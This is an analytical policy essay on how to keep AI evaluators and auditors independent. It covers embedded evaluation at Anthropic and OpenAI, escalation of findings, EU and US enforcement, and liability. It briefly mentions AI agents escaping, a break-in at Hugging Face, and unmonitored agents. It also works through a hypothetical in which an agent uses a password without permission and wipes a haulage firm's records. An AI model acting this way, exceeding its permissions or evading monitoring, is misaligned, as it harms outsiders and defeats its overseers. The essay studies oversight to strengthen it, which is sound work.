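The researchers also had pollution measured independently at plants under the usual system, so they could check the auditors' reports. For particulates, the soot and dust from chimneys, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, but 59% actually did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, as you would expect if they had been made up so that plants would pass.

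Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement can't have come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The plants' pollution also fell, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average compared with plants under the usual system. A standard deviation measures how widely plants differ from one another. The worst polluters made the largest reductions. The average effect is modest, but it is rare evidence that making overseers more independent changes how the organisations they oversee behave.

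The experiment tested several changes together, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from random assignment, central payment or repeat checks. Bonuses for accuracy began only in the second year, so they can't explain the improvement in the first.

Pollution is also easier to check than AI. An engineer can measure the same chimney again, though its emissions may have changed by then. If an evaluator concludes that a company's staff would ignore a serious alert, a second evaluator has no measurement to repeat. Repeat checks work much better for narrower questions. For example, a second team could rerun the same tests on a monitor and compare the results.

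### Captured without payment

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review how it had supervised banks. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) drew on interviews with New York Fed staff. Many said that supervisors deferred too much to the banks, and so looked for problems less aggressively and followed them up less forcefully. One employee said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Staff were also afraid to contradict their bosses, and the search for consensus weakened their findings.

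Beim's evidence is weaker than the Gujarat experiment's. He had no comparison group, and people who have just lived through a financial crisis may remember their colleagues' failures more readily than their successes. The three-week figure is also one employee's impression. METR's first embedded assessment at Anthropic lasted three weeks and found faults.

But the New York Fed already had two of the protections that the Gujarat experiment introduced, since it paid its own examiners and the banks didn't choose them. Its staff still described capture, so central payment and assignment by a third party are unlikely to be enough for evaluators who work on site.

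Beim recommended encouraging dissent and recruiting people who would speak up. The New York Fed later hired Carmen Segarra, assigned her to Goldman Sachs in 2011 and fired her in 2012. She said it fired her for refusing to soften a finding about Goldman's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit without deciding who was right. Whatever the reason, an organisation that wants independent-minded staff also has to decide what to do when one of them disagrees with everyone else.

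### Accenture's two roles

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic named Accenture as an embedded evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work, and Anthropic will pay for Accenture's part directly.

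Accenture also makes money from selling Claude. Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group with Accenture nine months earlier, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on its models. If Accenture's evaluators published something alarming about Claude, its consultants might find Claude projects harder to sell, even if Anthropic did nothing in response.

On the day of the September announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed an open letter on independence. Tom's Guide attributes it to a group of evaluators, probably the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group whose minimum conditions for embedded assessments Charnock and colleagues mention. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes the letter's main conditions. An organisation that provides embedded evaluators should not:

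- belong to a frontier AI company or have one govern it;
- have "other significant commercial business" with such companies;
- accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings.

Accenture clearly seems to fail the condition on other business, but nothing published suggests its pay depends on what it finds. The letter allows an AI company to pay its evaluators, so Anthropic's direct funding alone doesn't breach the conditions.

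Neither Anthropic nor Accenture has answered the objection about Accenture's other business. Anthropic did not respond to NPR's questions, and Accenture referred NPR to press releases that didn't mention the conflict. On funding, Anthropic argues that the work is urgent and no settled system exists to pay for it. It would prefer pooled or government money in the long term. Until then, it plans to use different evaluators under different funding arrangements, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*.

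In Accenture's favour, Anthropic points out that the firm knows how businesses use AI in practice, which a small research group may not. Accenture also plans to evaluate other developers, and Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that the firm made a similar business deal with OpenAI. Accenture therefore depends less on any one AI company, but it may depend more on businesses continuing to trust AI in general. The letter's condition also covers business with any frontier developer, not just the one under evaluation.

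The same problem arose in financial auditing. American law has barred accounting firms since 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, from selling many kinds of consulting to listed companies whose accounts they audit. Anthropic and Accenture could separate the two roles by having Faculty's evaluators report to people with no responsibility for sales, and by publishing how much Accenture earns from each role. This would be weaker than a ban, since the same shareholders would still own both businesses.

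### METR's refusal of payment

Donations provide most of METR's funding. Its supporters include The Audacious Project (a funding initiative based at TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and Britain's AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones. Unlike an auditor with one large client, it could therefore publish a report that damages an AI company without losing a fee.

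METR accepts free use of the companies' models, and discloses that this gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them. Adan and colleagues say an evaluator with such credits only partly controls its resources, because the provider can withdraw them, while one with a grant has control for the funded period. METR's cash is therefore more secure than its computing. The Hugging Face investigators used about $400,000 of OpenAI's credits in a few weeks, so METR would use up its donations quickly if it bought its own computing for every assessment.

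Refusing payment doesn't guarantee an overseer control of the text. According to Tom's Guide, when METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 in September without payment, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final wording.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and others have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but Sacks's concern is partly about personal ties. METR has disclosed some of these ties itself. NPR reports that METR works from a shared research centre that also hosts AI company staff, and that some people on one of its assessments had close personal relationships with company employees. METR says it recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs "required skills and potential bias".

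This is a reasonable policy in a small field, but it means METR may sometimes accept a conflict of interest to get an expert. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. Disclosure helps readers decide how sceptical to be, and it would help more if METR said which parts of an assessment the people with close ties had worked on.

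Donors can also bias an evaluator. Those who give because they fear AI may prefer alarming reports, and METR says in its mission statement that humanity could lose control of advanced AI. It is somewhat reassuring that METR agreed with Anthropic in May that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6's ability to automate research was very low.

Apollo Research takes a different view of payment, arguing in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should receive fair compensation as part of building an industry like larger, older ones. Donations could stop for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work, while steady fees let an evaluator train and keep staff. The open letter's conditions allow paid work as long as the fee doesn't depend on the findings, but they don't stop a company from giving its next contract to a more lenient evaluator.

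### The offer for Goodfire

Goodfire had unusually strong links to AI companies before it began working at OpenAI in November. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* summarises a report by The Information that OpenAI approached Goodfire several times during the summer. OpenAI was investigating safety incidents and wanted to use Goodfire's tools to understand its models' behaviour. A senior OpenAI manager suggested buying the firm for more than $5 billion or cooperating commercially in some other way. Investors had valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion in February.

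OpenAI and Goodfire did not agree on a purchase. Goodfire's managers reportedly thought the firm could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers. This reason for independence is commercial, and a higher offer from OpenAI could make selling more attractive.

The prospect of being bought offers an overseer both payment and future employment. Goodfire's owners stood to receive at least four times the February valuation. In Tirole's terms, this would have been a very cheap favour, because OpenAI would have got a company it wanted in return. Nobody has shown that the talks affected Goodfire's work, and Goodfire may not feel much pressure to please OpenAI, since it has already turned down one offer. But a firm that might sell itself to the company it evaluates would not reassure many readers.

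Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, also owns a small part of Goodfire. It invested $1 million in 2025, 2% of the $50 million funding round described in SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025). Amodei said the investment reflected Anthropic's belief in research on how models work internally. A holding that small is unlikely to give Anthropic much influence, but OpenAI would have good reason to ask who can see Goodfire's results.

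Thezvi likens Goodfire's present job to contract work for OpenAI, and these links matter less for that job than they would for an audit. The conflict would become serious if OpenAI used Goodfire's work to assure the public that its models were safe.

### What might keep overseers independent

Rotation is meant to stop overseers from becoming too familiar with the organisation they oversee. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, studied China, where the partner in charge of a company's audit must be replaced after a fixed period. Auditors required more corrections to the accounts in the departing partner's last year and in the successor's first. Departing partners may have been more careful because someone else was about to see their work.

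AI evaluators would need postings long enough to learn the systems. If learning takes three months, it uses a quarter of a one-year posting but only a twelfth of a three-year posting. A host with six evaluators could replace one every four months, so each would stay for two years and five would always know the systems. However, rotation doesn't address problems of money or access, and Beim's interviewee thought capture could begin within weeks.

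A cooling-off period makes a future job less attractive by delaying it. The research on bankers and analysts is mixed, so its value is uncertain, and much depends on which jobs it covers. Charnock and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period to protect trade secrets, but that kind might still allow an overseer to join the host, and could even make the host the most obvious next employer. To protect independence, it would also have to cover jobs at the host, which would make recruitment even harder.

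Pooled funding makes an evaluator's income depend less on satisfying any one company. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, with the first money coming through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry association. The Gujarat experiment supports central payment, but it tested this together with other changes, so it doesn't show that central payment works alone. A company that pays into a pool but still picks its evaluator keeps much of its influence. The companies may also share an interest in undemanding evaluators, so people from outside the industry would need to control the fund's spending.

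Having a third party assign the evaluator takes the choice away from the organisation being overseen, and the best evidence for this approach comes from Gujarat. Current American proposals do not go this far. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, provides for independent verification organisations, which under the original proposal would need a government licence to test AI companies. California has passed one law setting up a framework for such organisations and another creating a registry of AI auditors. OpenAI and Anthropic supported both laws. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom developed the idea of these organisations, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on AI companies for revenue and start "rubber-stamping".

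A licence can exclude incompetent evaluators, but Gujarat's auditors needed the regulator's approval and still reported falsely when the plants they audited chose and paid them. A body that assigns evaluators would also have to stop companies from rejecting every demanding evaluator on security grounds. It could allow each company one or two refusals and publish the reasons. With so few qualified teams, random assignment might mean choosing among only two or three, but that would still stop a company from always picking the most lenient.

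None of this stops a company from cutting off an evaluator it dislikes. To prevent that, the evaluator needs a right to access for a fixed term, and a neutral body to decide whether there are grounds for ending the agreement early. Kokotajlo wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be, which would at least make access depend less on the company's goodwill.

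Review by colleagues off site can correct for familiarity without moving anyone. Someone who has never met the host's engineers can reread the evidence and ask why their colleagues called a fault minor in the draft. The repeat checks in Gujarat come closest to testing this, though the engineers who did them took new readings and did not just review the auditors' reports. Beim's interviews suggest that review can also weaken findings, because discussion with colleagues and bosses was part of what weakened them at the New York Fed. An evaluation organisation could guard against this by recording each change that reviewers make to a finding and letting the people on site publish a dissent.

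Reviewers also have to see the evidence, and the restrictions on METR's report from the first Anthropic pilot made that difficult. Agreements could name two or three off-site reviewers in advance and let them read the evidence on the host's machines, so the host would give up little secrecy.

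## What can an overseer do when its findings are ignored?

An independent overseer with good evidence still fails if the host doesn't act on it. Suppose an evaluator tells an AI company that one team's agents have no monitor, and three months later they still have none. The evaluator could repeat the advice in private, publish it, take it to the board, refuse to give the company a favourable opinion, or tell the government, which may be able to order a fix or fine the company. Each step is generally harder for the host to ignore than the one before, but fewer overseers can take it.

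| Means of pressure | Who has it today | What the host can do in return |
|---|---|---|
| Private advice | Auditors, embedded evaluators, inspectors and a supplier's on-site staff | Do nothing, or keep postponing the repair |
| Published finding | METR at Anthropic, with narrow redactions; METR, Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI, with broader limits; SecureBio only if Anthropic approves | Redact it, dispute it, or let the agreement lapse |
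| Escalation to the board or a similar body | Transluce, whose unredacted report goes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | Persuade the board that managers have the matter in hand |
| Refusal of a favourable opinion | External auditors; METR in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Release the model anyway, or find a more lenient auditor |
| Report to government | Government inspectors; evaluators only where their agreement or whistleblower law allows it | Invoke confidentiality, or end access |
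| Legal order or fine | Regulators and courts | Challenge it in court, or lobby to change the law |

### Pressure without a law

Private advice works well when the host wants to know. During METR's March pilot, Anthropic closed one monitoring gap less than 24 hours after METR pointed it out, according to Charnock and colleagues. But METR's public account describes no formal procedure to follow if Anthropic refused to fix a gap. A supplier's on-site staff can rarely do more than advise privately either, although the supplier may be able to suspend the service if it runs the model itself.

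If an overseer publishes its findings in enough detail, customers, investors and regulators can see that a company has not fixed a problem. According to CNA, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report after testing its monitoring, but the public got only a broad summary. An outsider who wanted to press OpenAI about a particular weakness would have had little information to use.

Charnock and colleagues also discuss an "exit clause", which would let a company block publication of the findings as long as the public learned the purpose and dates of the assessment. The clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but the company would be most tempted to block the findings it least wanted to act on.

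If managers won't act, the evaluator can report to someone above them. Charnock and colleagues would send findings first to a named senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. That person may want to play down a costly finding, or may lack the authority to delay a release. Serious or unresolved concerns would then go to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors. The paper does not specify which concerns are serious enough to escalate. A fixed rule, such as sending the board any serious finding still open after 30 days, would let evaluators escalate without accusing anyone of stalling.

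An auditor can put pressure on a host by refusing a favourable opinion only if the host needs one. A listed company must file audited accounts, so its auditor's refusal causes immediate trouble. No AI company needs METR's agreement to release a model. Claude Opus 4.6 was already on sale when METR concluded in May that Anthropic's evidence on automated research was inadequate.

The host's strongest response to any of this is to end access. It can do so quietly by not renewing a four-month agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI would face some embarrassment, because their chief executives publicly promised embedded evaluation. An agreement could add to that embarrassment by requiring the company to publish its reasons for ending access early, and by letting evaluators publish what they had already found.

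Evaluators who report findings to a government run the greatest risk of losing access. Charnock and colleagues would reserve such reports for exceptional cases, such as an imminent threat to safety, and concede that companies may not accept them while assessments are voluntary. They also want individual evaluators who report serious risks to the authorities to be protected from retaliation by both their own employer and the AI company.

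### Has anyone checked the repair?

OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified this when they published their summary in October. OpenAI has its own reasons to want working monitors, so there is no particular reason to doubt that it changed something. But engineers can block the exact method an evaluator used and miss a close variant, or a later update can undo their work. The statement also gives no assurance about weaknesses outside production safeguards.

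To verify a repair, an evaluator has to repeat the original test, try variants of it, and test again after the software changes. One repeat may be enough for a plain coding error. A monitor that is an AI model is harder to check, because it may catch an action on one attempt and miss it on the next. If the repaired monitor catches the action in 20 out of 20 attempts, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than about 14% of such attempts (1 − 0.05^(1/20)). To get that figure below 1%, the evaluator needs about 300 attempts without a miss.

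Charnock and colleagues want the company to publish a follow-up report after each assessment. It would list the recommendations the company intends to adopt, with a plan and timetable for each, and give reasons for declining the others. The company would then publish progress updates. Evaluators could recommend a deadline for each fix and, if they have continuous access, test whether it works and keeps working. The evaluators' quarterly reports would list any issues still unresolved.

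Suppose the evaluators report the unmonitored team in January and the company promises a monitor by March. If the April report still lists the problem, anyone can see that the company missed its own deadline, and explaining that would be much harder than ignoring private advice. But unless the evaluators re-test, the follow-up report is only another statement by the company, and evaluators who have left may not learn until their next visit that the company never added the monitor.

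### What the European Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can demand documents and information, evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, and tell a provider to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

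The Commission has so far used only the mildest of these powers. Its AI Office sent providers its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. On 6 November it asked both companies more specific questions about incidents, including how many there had been and which had happened in Europe.

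Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained these questions in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Companies must report serious incidents, and she said OpenAI and Anthropic had done so. But the reports did not give the Commission an overall picture, and it had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. The Commission can put much more pressure on companies than METR can, but so far it has relied on what companies and journalists tell it.

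The AI Act may not cover the incidents, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts therefore doubt that the Act applies. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico says the exemption ends when a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's unnamed sources suggest that the incidents could also be treated as failures of risk assessment. The companies could also point out that the Hugging Face break-in ended nearly three weeks before the enforcement powers took effect.

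These arguments may soon be tested. In December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. A company facing a fine can go to court, and an American one may also get help from the US government, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target US firms.

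European law also makes it riskier for the host to end an overseer's access. Virkkunen says that providers of very capable models are legally required to have outside experts test those models. A company could still replace a demanding evaluator with a more lenient one, but it could not easily avoid outside evaluation.

### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give outside evaluators in the United States legal rights that they now have to negotiate. It would require the largest developers to hire a licensed independent verification organisation (a verifier) for continuing assessments. The requirement would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, and would cover their internal use of models as well as their products. The verifier could demand unredacted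 records and access to staff and systems. The developer could impose only narrow security rules.

The bill also sets a timetable for answering findings. The verifier reports at least every six months and sends the report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot negotiate changes before the government sees it. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about each recommended correction. The verifier then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether these steps are enough, and the developer must pass that opinion to the government within 30 days of receiving the report. Officials can order a new assessment at any time to check the corrections. If the verifier later learns that the developer's account of a correction is no longer accurate, it has seven days to report this.

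Verifiers would have a reason to put unwelcome findings in writing. A verifier can lose its licence if models it has approved turn out to lack adequate protection against catastrophe. It can keep the licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient correction, which the developer failed to make.

A developer that broke these rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. But the violations listed in this part of the bill are acts such as refusing access or failing to respond, and the list does not clearly include failing to make a recommended repair. A developer might send an inadequate plan on day 14, receive an unfavourable opinion on day 21 and forward it on day 30 without breaking any of these duties. Other provisions could still apply, because developers must comply with their own published safety frameworks and the government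 could write rules that make some corrections compulsory.

The bill's strongest power is the emergency order. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a new finding. Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful disobedience would be a crime. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court.

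For this purpose, a catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. OpenAI's message board would hardly have looked like a catastrophe in June. The break-in came within two weeks of the 27 June alert, so a verifier who had reported the board on the day of the alert could still have been waiting for OpenAI's written reply when it happened.

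Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that proposed these verifiers, supports the bill but wants to fill this gap. It says the government needs ways to make companies correct weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. A power to order a specific repair by a specific date would do this with much less disruption than suspending a model.

The bill is not law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, and the House sent it to committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package could reach a vote in December. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) notes that there was still no comprehensive federal law on 2 December. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new session in January,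 it lapses and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

The next version of the bill will probably differ. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Trahan is rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte. The original would stop states from setting their own rules for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which would affect laws such as Illinois's SB 315. Trahan's revision would keep state laws that protect people better than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats won both houses in November, which improves her chances of getting it through Congress, but Trump could veto it.

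### When is a fine large enough?

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if the fine it expects to pay is at least as large as what it would gain by breaking the rule. If *p* is the chance that the authorities detect and punish a violation, *F* is the fine and *g* is the gain, the rule deters when

*p* × *F* ≥ *g*.

For a company with a yearly turnover of $50 billion, a 3% fine would be $1.5 billion. With a 20% chance of detection, the expected fine is $300 million, a little over two days' revenue, and the rule deters only violations worth less than that. Postponing a major release for several weeks to repair a monitor could well cost more.

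Better access raises *p*, and a stronger law raises *F*. The table shows the largest gain that each combination would deter:

| Chance of detection and punishment | No fine | Fine of 1% ($500 million) | Fine of 3% ($1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0 | $25 million | $75 million |
| 20% | $0 | $100 million | $300 million |
| 60% | $0 | $300 million | $900 million |

In this calculation, an evaluator with excellent access deters nothing if nobody can impose a fine. In practice, a company would still risk lawsuits and lost customers, which work like an uncertain fine. A regulator that can impose a large fine but has poor access deters little more, and the Commission may be close to that position now.

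Access also raises *p* only if the findings reach someone who can act. Suppose evaluators see 80% of violations, the regulator hears about half of those, and it punishes half of the ones it hears about. Then *p* is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%. If evaluators saw every violation, *p* would rise only to 25%. If they still saw 80% but had to report all of them to the regulator, *p* would double to 40%, and the 3% fine would deter violations that gain the company up to $600 million. For a company like this one, a duty to report may help more than another six evaluators.

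Unlike the 3% fine, the FRONTIER Act's ordinary penalty grows with time. At $1 million a day, one violation would have to last 1,500 days to match that fine. A 100-day violation with a 20% chance of detection would carry an expected penalty of $20 million, too little to deter anyone who stood to gain more. Disobeying an emergency order carries a heavier penalty, which could reach $900 million per violation over 90 days. Detection would also be likely because officials would already be watching.

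A fine cannot directly deter misconduct that managers don't know about, and it may discourage them from looking for it. A regulator can deal with this by charging less for violations that a company reports itself, as the FAA does. A company that stays silent pays *p* × *F* on average (the chance of detection times the full fine), so it should prefer to report whenever the reduced fine is lower than that. If the full fine is $1.5 billion, the reduced fine would have to be below $300 million with a 20% chance of detection, and below $75 million with a 5% chance. A regulator that is less likely to detect violations therefore has to offer a lower fine to get companies to report them.

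### Should a government be able to block a model?

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argues that the government should have the power to block or reverse the release of a dangerous model. He says he previously favoured transparency rules because nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, and premature laws might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He now considers the dangers clear enough to justify binding rules, and cites the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as the best evidence.

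One proposal is to regulate AI on the model of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Qualified third parties would have to test the most powerful models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency could run the tests or license private organisations to run them. The government could stop a release only over these four risks, and the law would need safeguards against political favouritism.

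Amodei's support is more persuasive than a rival's would be because these rules would bind his own company, though a large developer can afford testing more easily than a small one. President Trump finds the position absurd. In a September post quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He also called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, argued more mildly that Congress cannot rush AI legislation.

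The practical case for voluntary oversight is that companies will show more to people who can't punish them. Evaluators have already found and reported weaknesses this way, and some were fixed within a day. Rules also go out of date quickly, and Broadband Breakfast reports that the White House wants a "minimally burdensome national standard". *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that White House officials have considered a watchdog modelled on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine or expel its members, so a close copy would be much less voluntary than METR's arrangement with Anthropic.

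A more worrying objection is that officials might abuse the power to block models. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends avoiding any regulatory apparatus that is "likely to be misused". It would instead have Congress require incident reports, whistleblower protections and transparency about the risks of automated AI research. Anthropic's experience supports the concern, since a court found in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism.

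Even without a blocking power, the government could abuse other laws to restrict AI models. Earlier in the summer, it placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models and then lifted them. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would at least require written reasons, expire after a fixed time and face review in court. They would also be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This protects better against abuse than leaving officials to look for an older statute that seems to fit.

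Amodei's proposal is weak in a different way because it concentrates on release. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so a power to block its release would have changed nothing. Orders under the FRONTIER Act can cover a model that a company uses only internally, but someone with access would first have to notice the danger and report it.

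## Who answers when oversight fails?

Suppose an AI company uses its own agents for internal software work. One of them uses a password without permission, breaks into the server of a small haulage firm and wipes the firm's booking records. The firm loses $2 million. The AI company's monitor does not cover that group of agents, so nobody with the power to act learns of the danger in time.

An external auditor had missed this gap the previous autumn and given the company's monitoring a favourable opinion. An embedded evaluator had found it in June and told the company, which redacted the finding from the public report and put off the repair.

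### Who owes what to whom

The haulage firm would probably sue the AI company for negligence, arguing that the company's lack of reasonable care caused the loss. In California, a law called AB 316 has, since January 2026, barred the company from defending itself by saying that the agent acted on its own. The company could still argue that the firm has no claim, because American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, and it is unsettled whether wiped records count as damaged property. The evaluator's warning in June would help the firm greatly, since it would show that the company knew about the gap.

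The auditor owes competent work to the AI company that hired it, but probably owes the haulage firm very little. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), California's Supreme Court held that financial auditors generally owe a duty of care only to their clients, but have a narrower liability to people they meant their report to influence. The haulage firm had never read the audit. If the agent had injured someone, a court might have taken a stricter view, because some American courts have held careless safety inspectors liable to people who never hired them.

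The embedded evaluator's main duties are also to the AI company, under the agreement that gives it access. The evaluator may have done everything the agreement required by reporting the gap to the company and telling no one else. The haulage firm might argue that someone who knows of a danger should warn the people it threatens. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 1976, when it ruled that psychotherapists must take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. The comparison is weak, because in June the evaluator could not have known which firm an agent would attack.

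If the AI company had instead sold the agent to a retailer, and the agent had done the same damage while working there, the haulage firm could sue both companies. The contract between them would largely decide how they shared the cost. Business software contracts often limit the supplier's liability to about a year's fees. If the retailer paid $400,000 a year for the agent and had to compensate the firm in full, it could recover only $400,000 of the $2 million from the supplier. The limit would not bind the haulage firm, which never signed the contract, but the supplier could blame the retailer for giving the agent too many permissions. Under new EU product liability rules, software makers can be liable without fault, but only individuals can claim compensation, so the firm could not use them.

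| Party | Owes duties mainly to | Source of the duties | What is untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | The people its agents harm, and the state | Negligence law; SB 53 | Whether a firm can recover the cost of wiped records |
| External auditor | The host that hired it | Its contract; AB 1405 from 2029 | Whether an injured outsider can sue an AI auditor |
| Embedded evaluator | The host and its own employer | The access agreement | Whether it must ever warn possible victims |
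| Supplier | Its customer, and perhaps people its agents harm | The sales contract; negligence and product law | How courts would divide the blame with the customer |

### What the AI company must tell California

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 calculations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. They also have two reporting duties:

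- **Incidents.** The developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.
- **Internal use.** The developer must also send this office its summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. If they are not quarterly, it must give the office its schedule in writing.

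The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

The AI company might not have to report the attack on the haulage firm. SB 53 sets the same threshold for a catastrophe as the FRONTIER Act, and the firm's loss is one five-hundredth of the $1 billion in damage it requires. When nobody is hurt and no catastrophe occurs, an incident is reportable only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agent used a password without permission, but it may not have deceived anyone.

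The regular summaries might not mention the gap either. A company that considered the gap irrelevant to catastrophic risk could truthfully report that this risk was very low. The summaries are also exempt from public records requests, so the haulage firm could not have checked whether they mentioned the gap.

SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents too. An embedded evaluator could file such a report, but only if its access agreement allowed this or the evaluator was willing to risk a lawsuit.

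It's unclear when a company "discovers" an incident. OpenAI's staff saw an agent using a message board weeks before the company worked out what its agents had done to Hugging Face. If the 15 days start when any employee sees the evidence, a company could miss the deadline before its managers know about that evidence. If they start only when managers understand what happened, a company with poor internal communication gets more time.

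### What California will require of auditors

Two further laws, both signed on 9 September 2026, deal with the overseers. According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), California must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may carry out "covered" audits, which assess the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law.

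A registered auditor must give the company a signed report that includes:

- the scope, the results and the documents needed to support them;
- for each fault, measures that would reasonably correct it, where appropriate;
- whether the company has followed its own safety procedures within the scope of the audit;
- anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess, and any important gaps in its evidence or access.

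The last item could have exposed the AI company's problem if the audit's scope covered all agents but the auditor had examined only some of them. But AB 1405 requires the auditor to send the report only to the audited company, so the haulage firm might first see it in court. The auditor must keep its supporting evidence for at least ten years, which would help there.

Under AB 1405, an auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration after written notice and a chance to correct or contest the violation, and the state can refer the case to the attorney general. The measure sets no fines of its own and does not expressly give injured outsiders a right to sue. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards automatically satisfy the measure's independence rules, and they also satisfy its reporting rules if their reports cover the required subjects.

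The law may not cover embedded evaluators. It defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system "on behalf of a third party", which may not describe a nonprofit that chooses its own questions and pays for its own work. But METR's tests of a monitor could look like a covered audit if the company committed to using that monitor in its safety framework, which state law requires it to follow.

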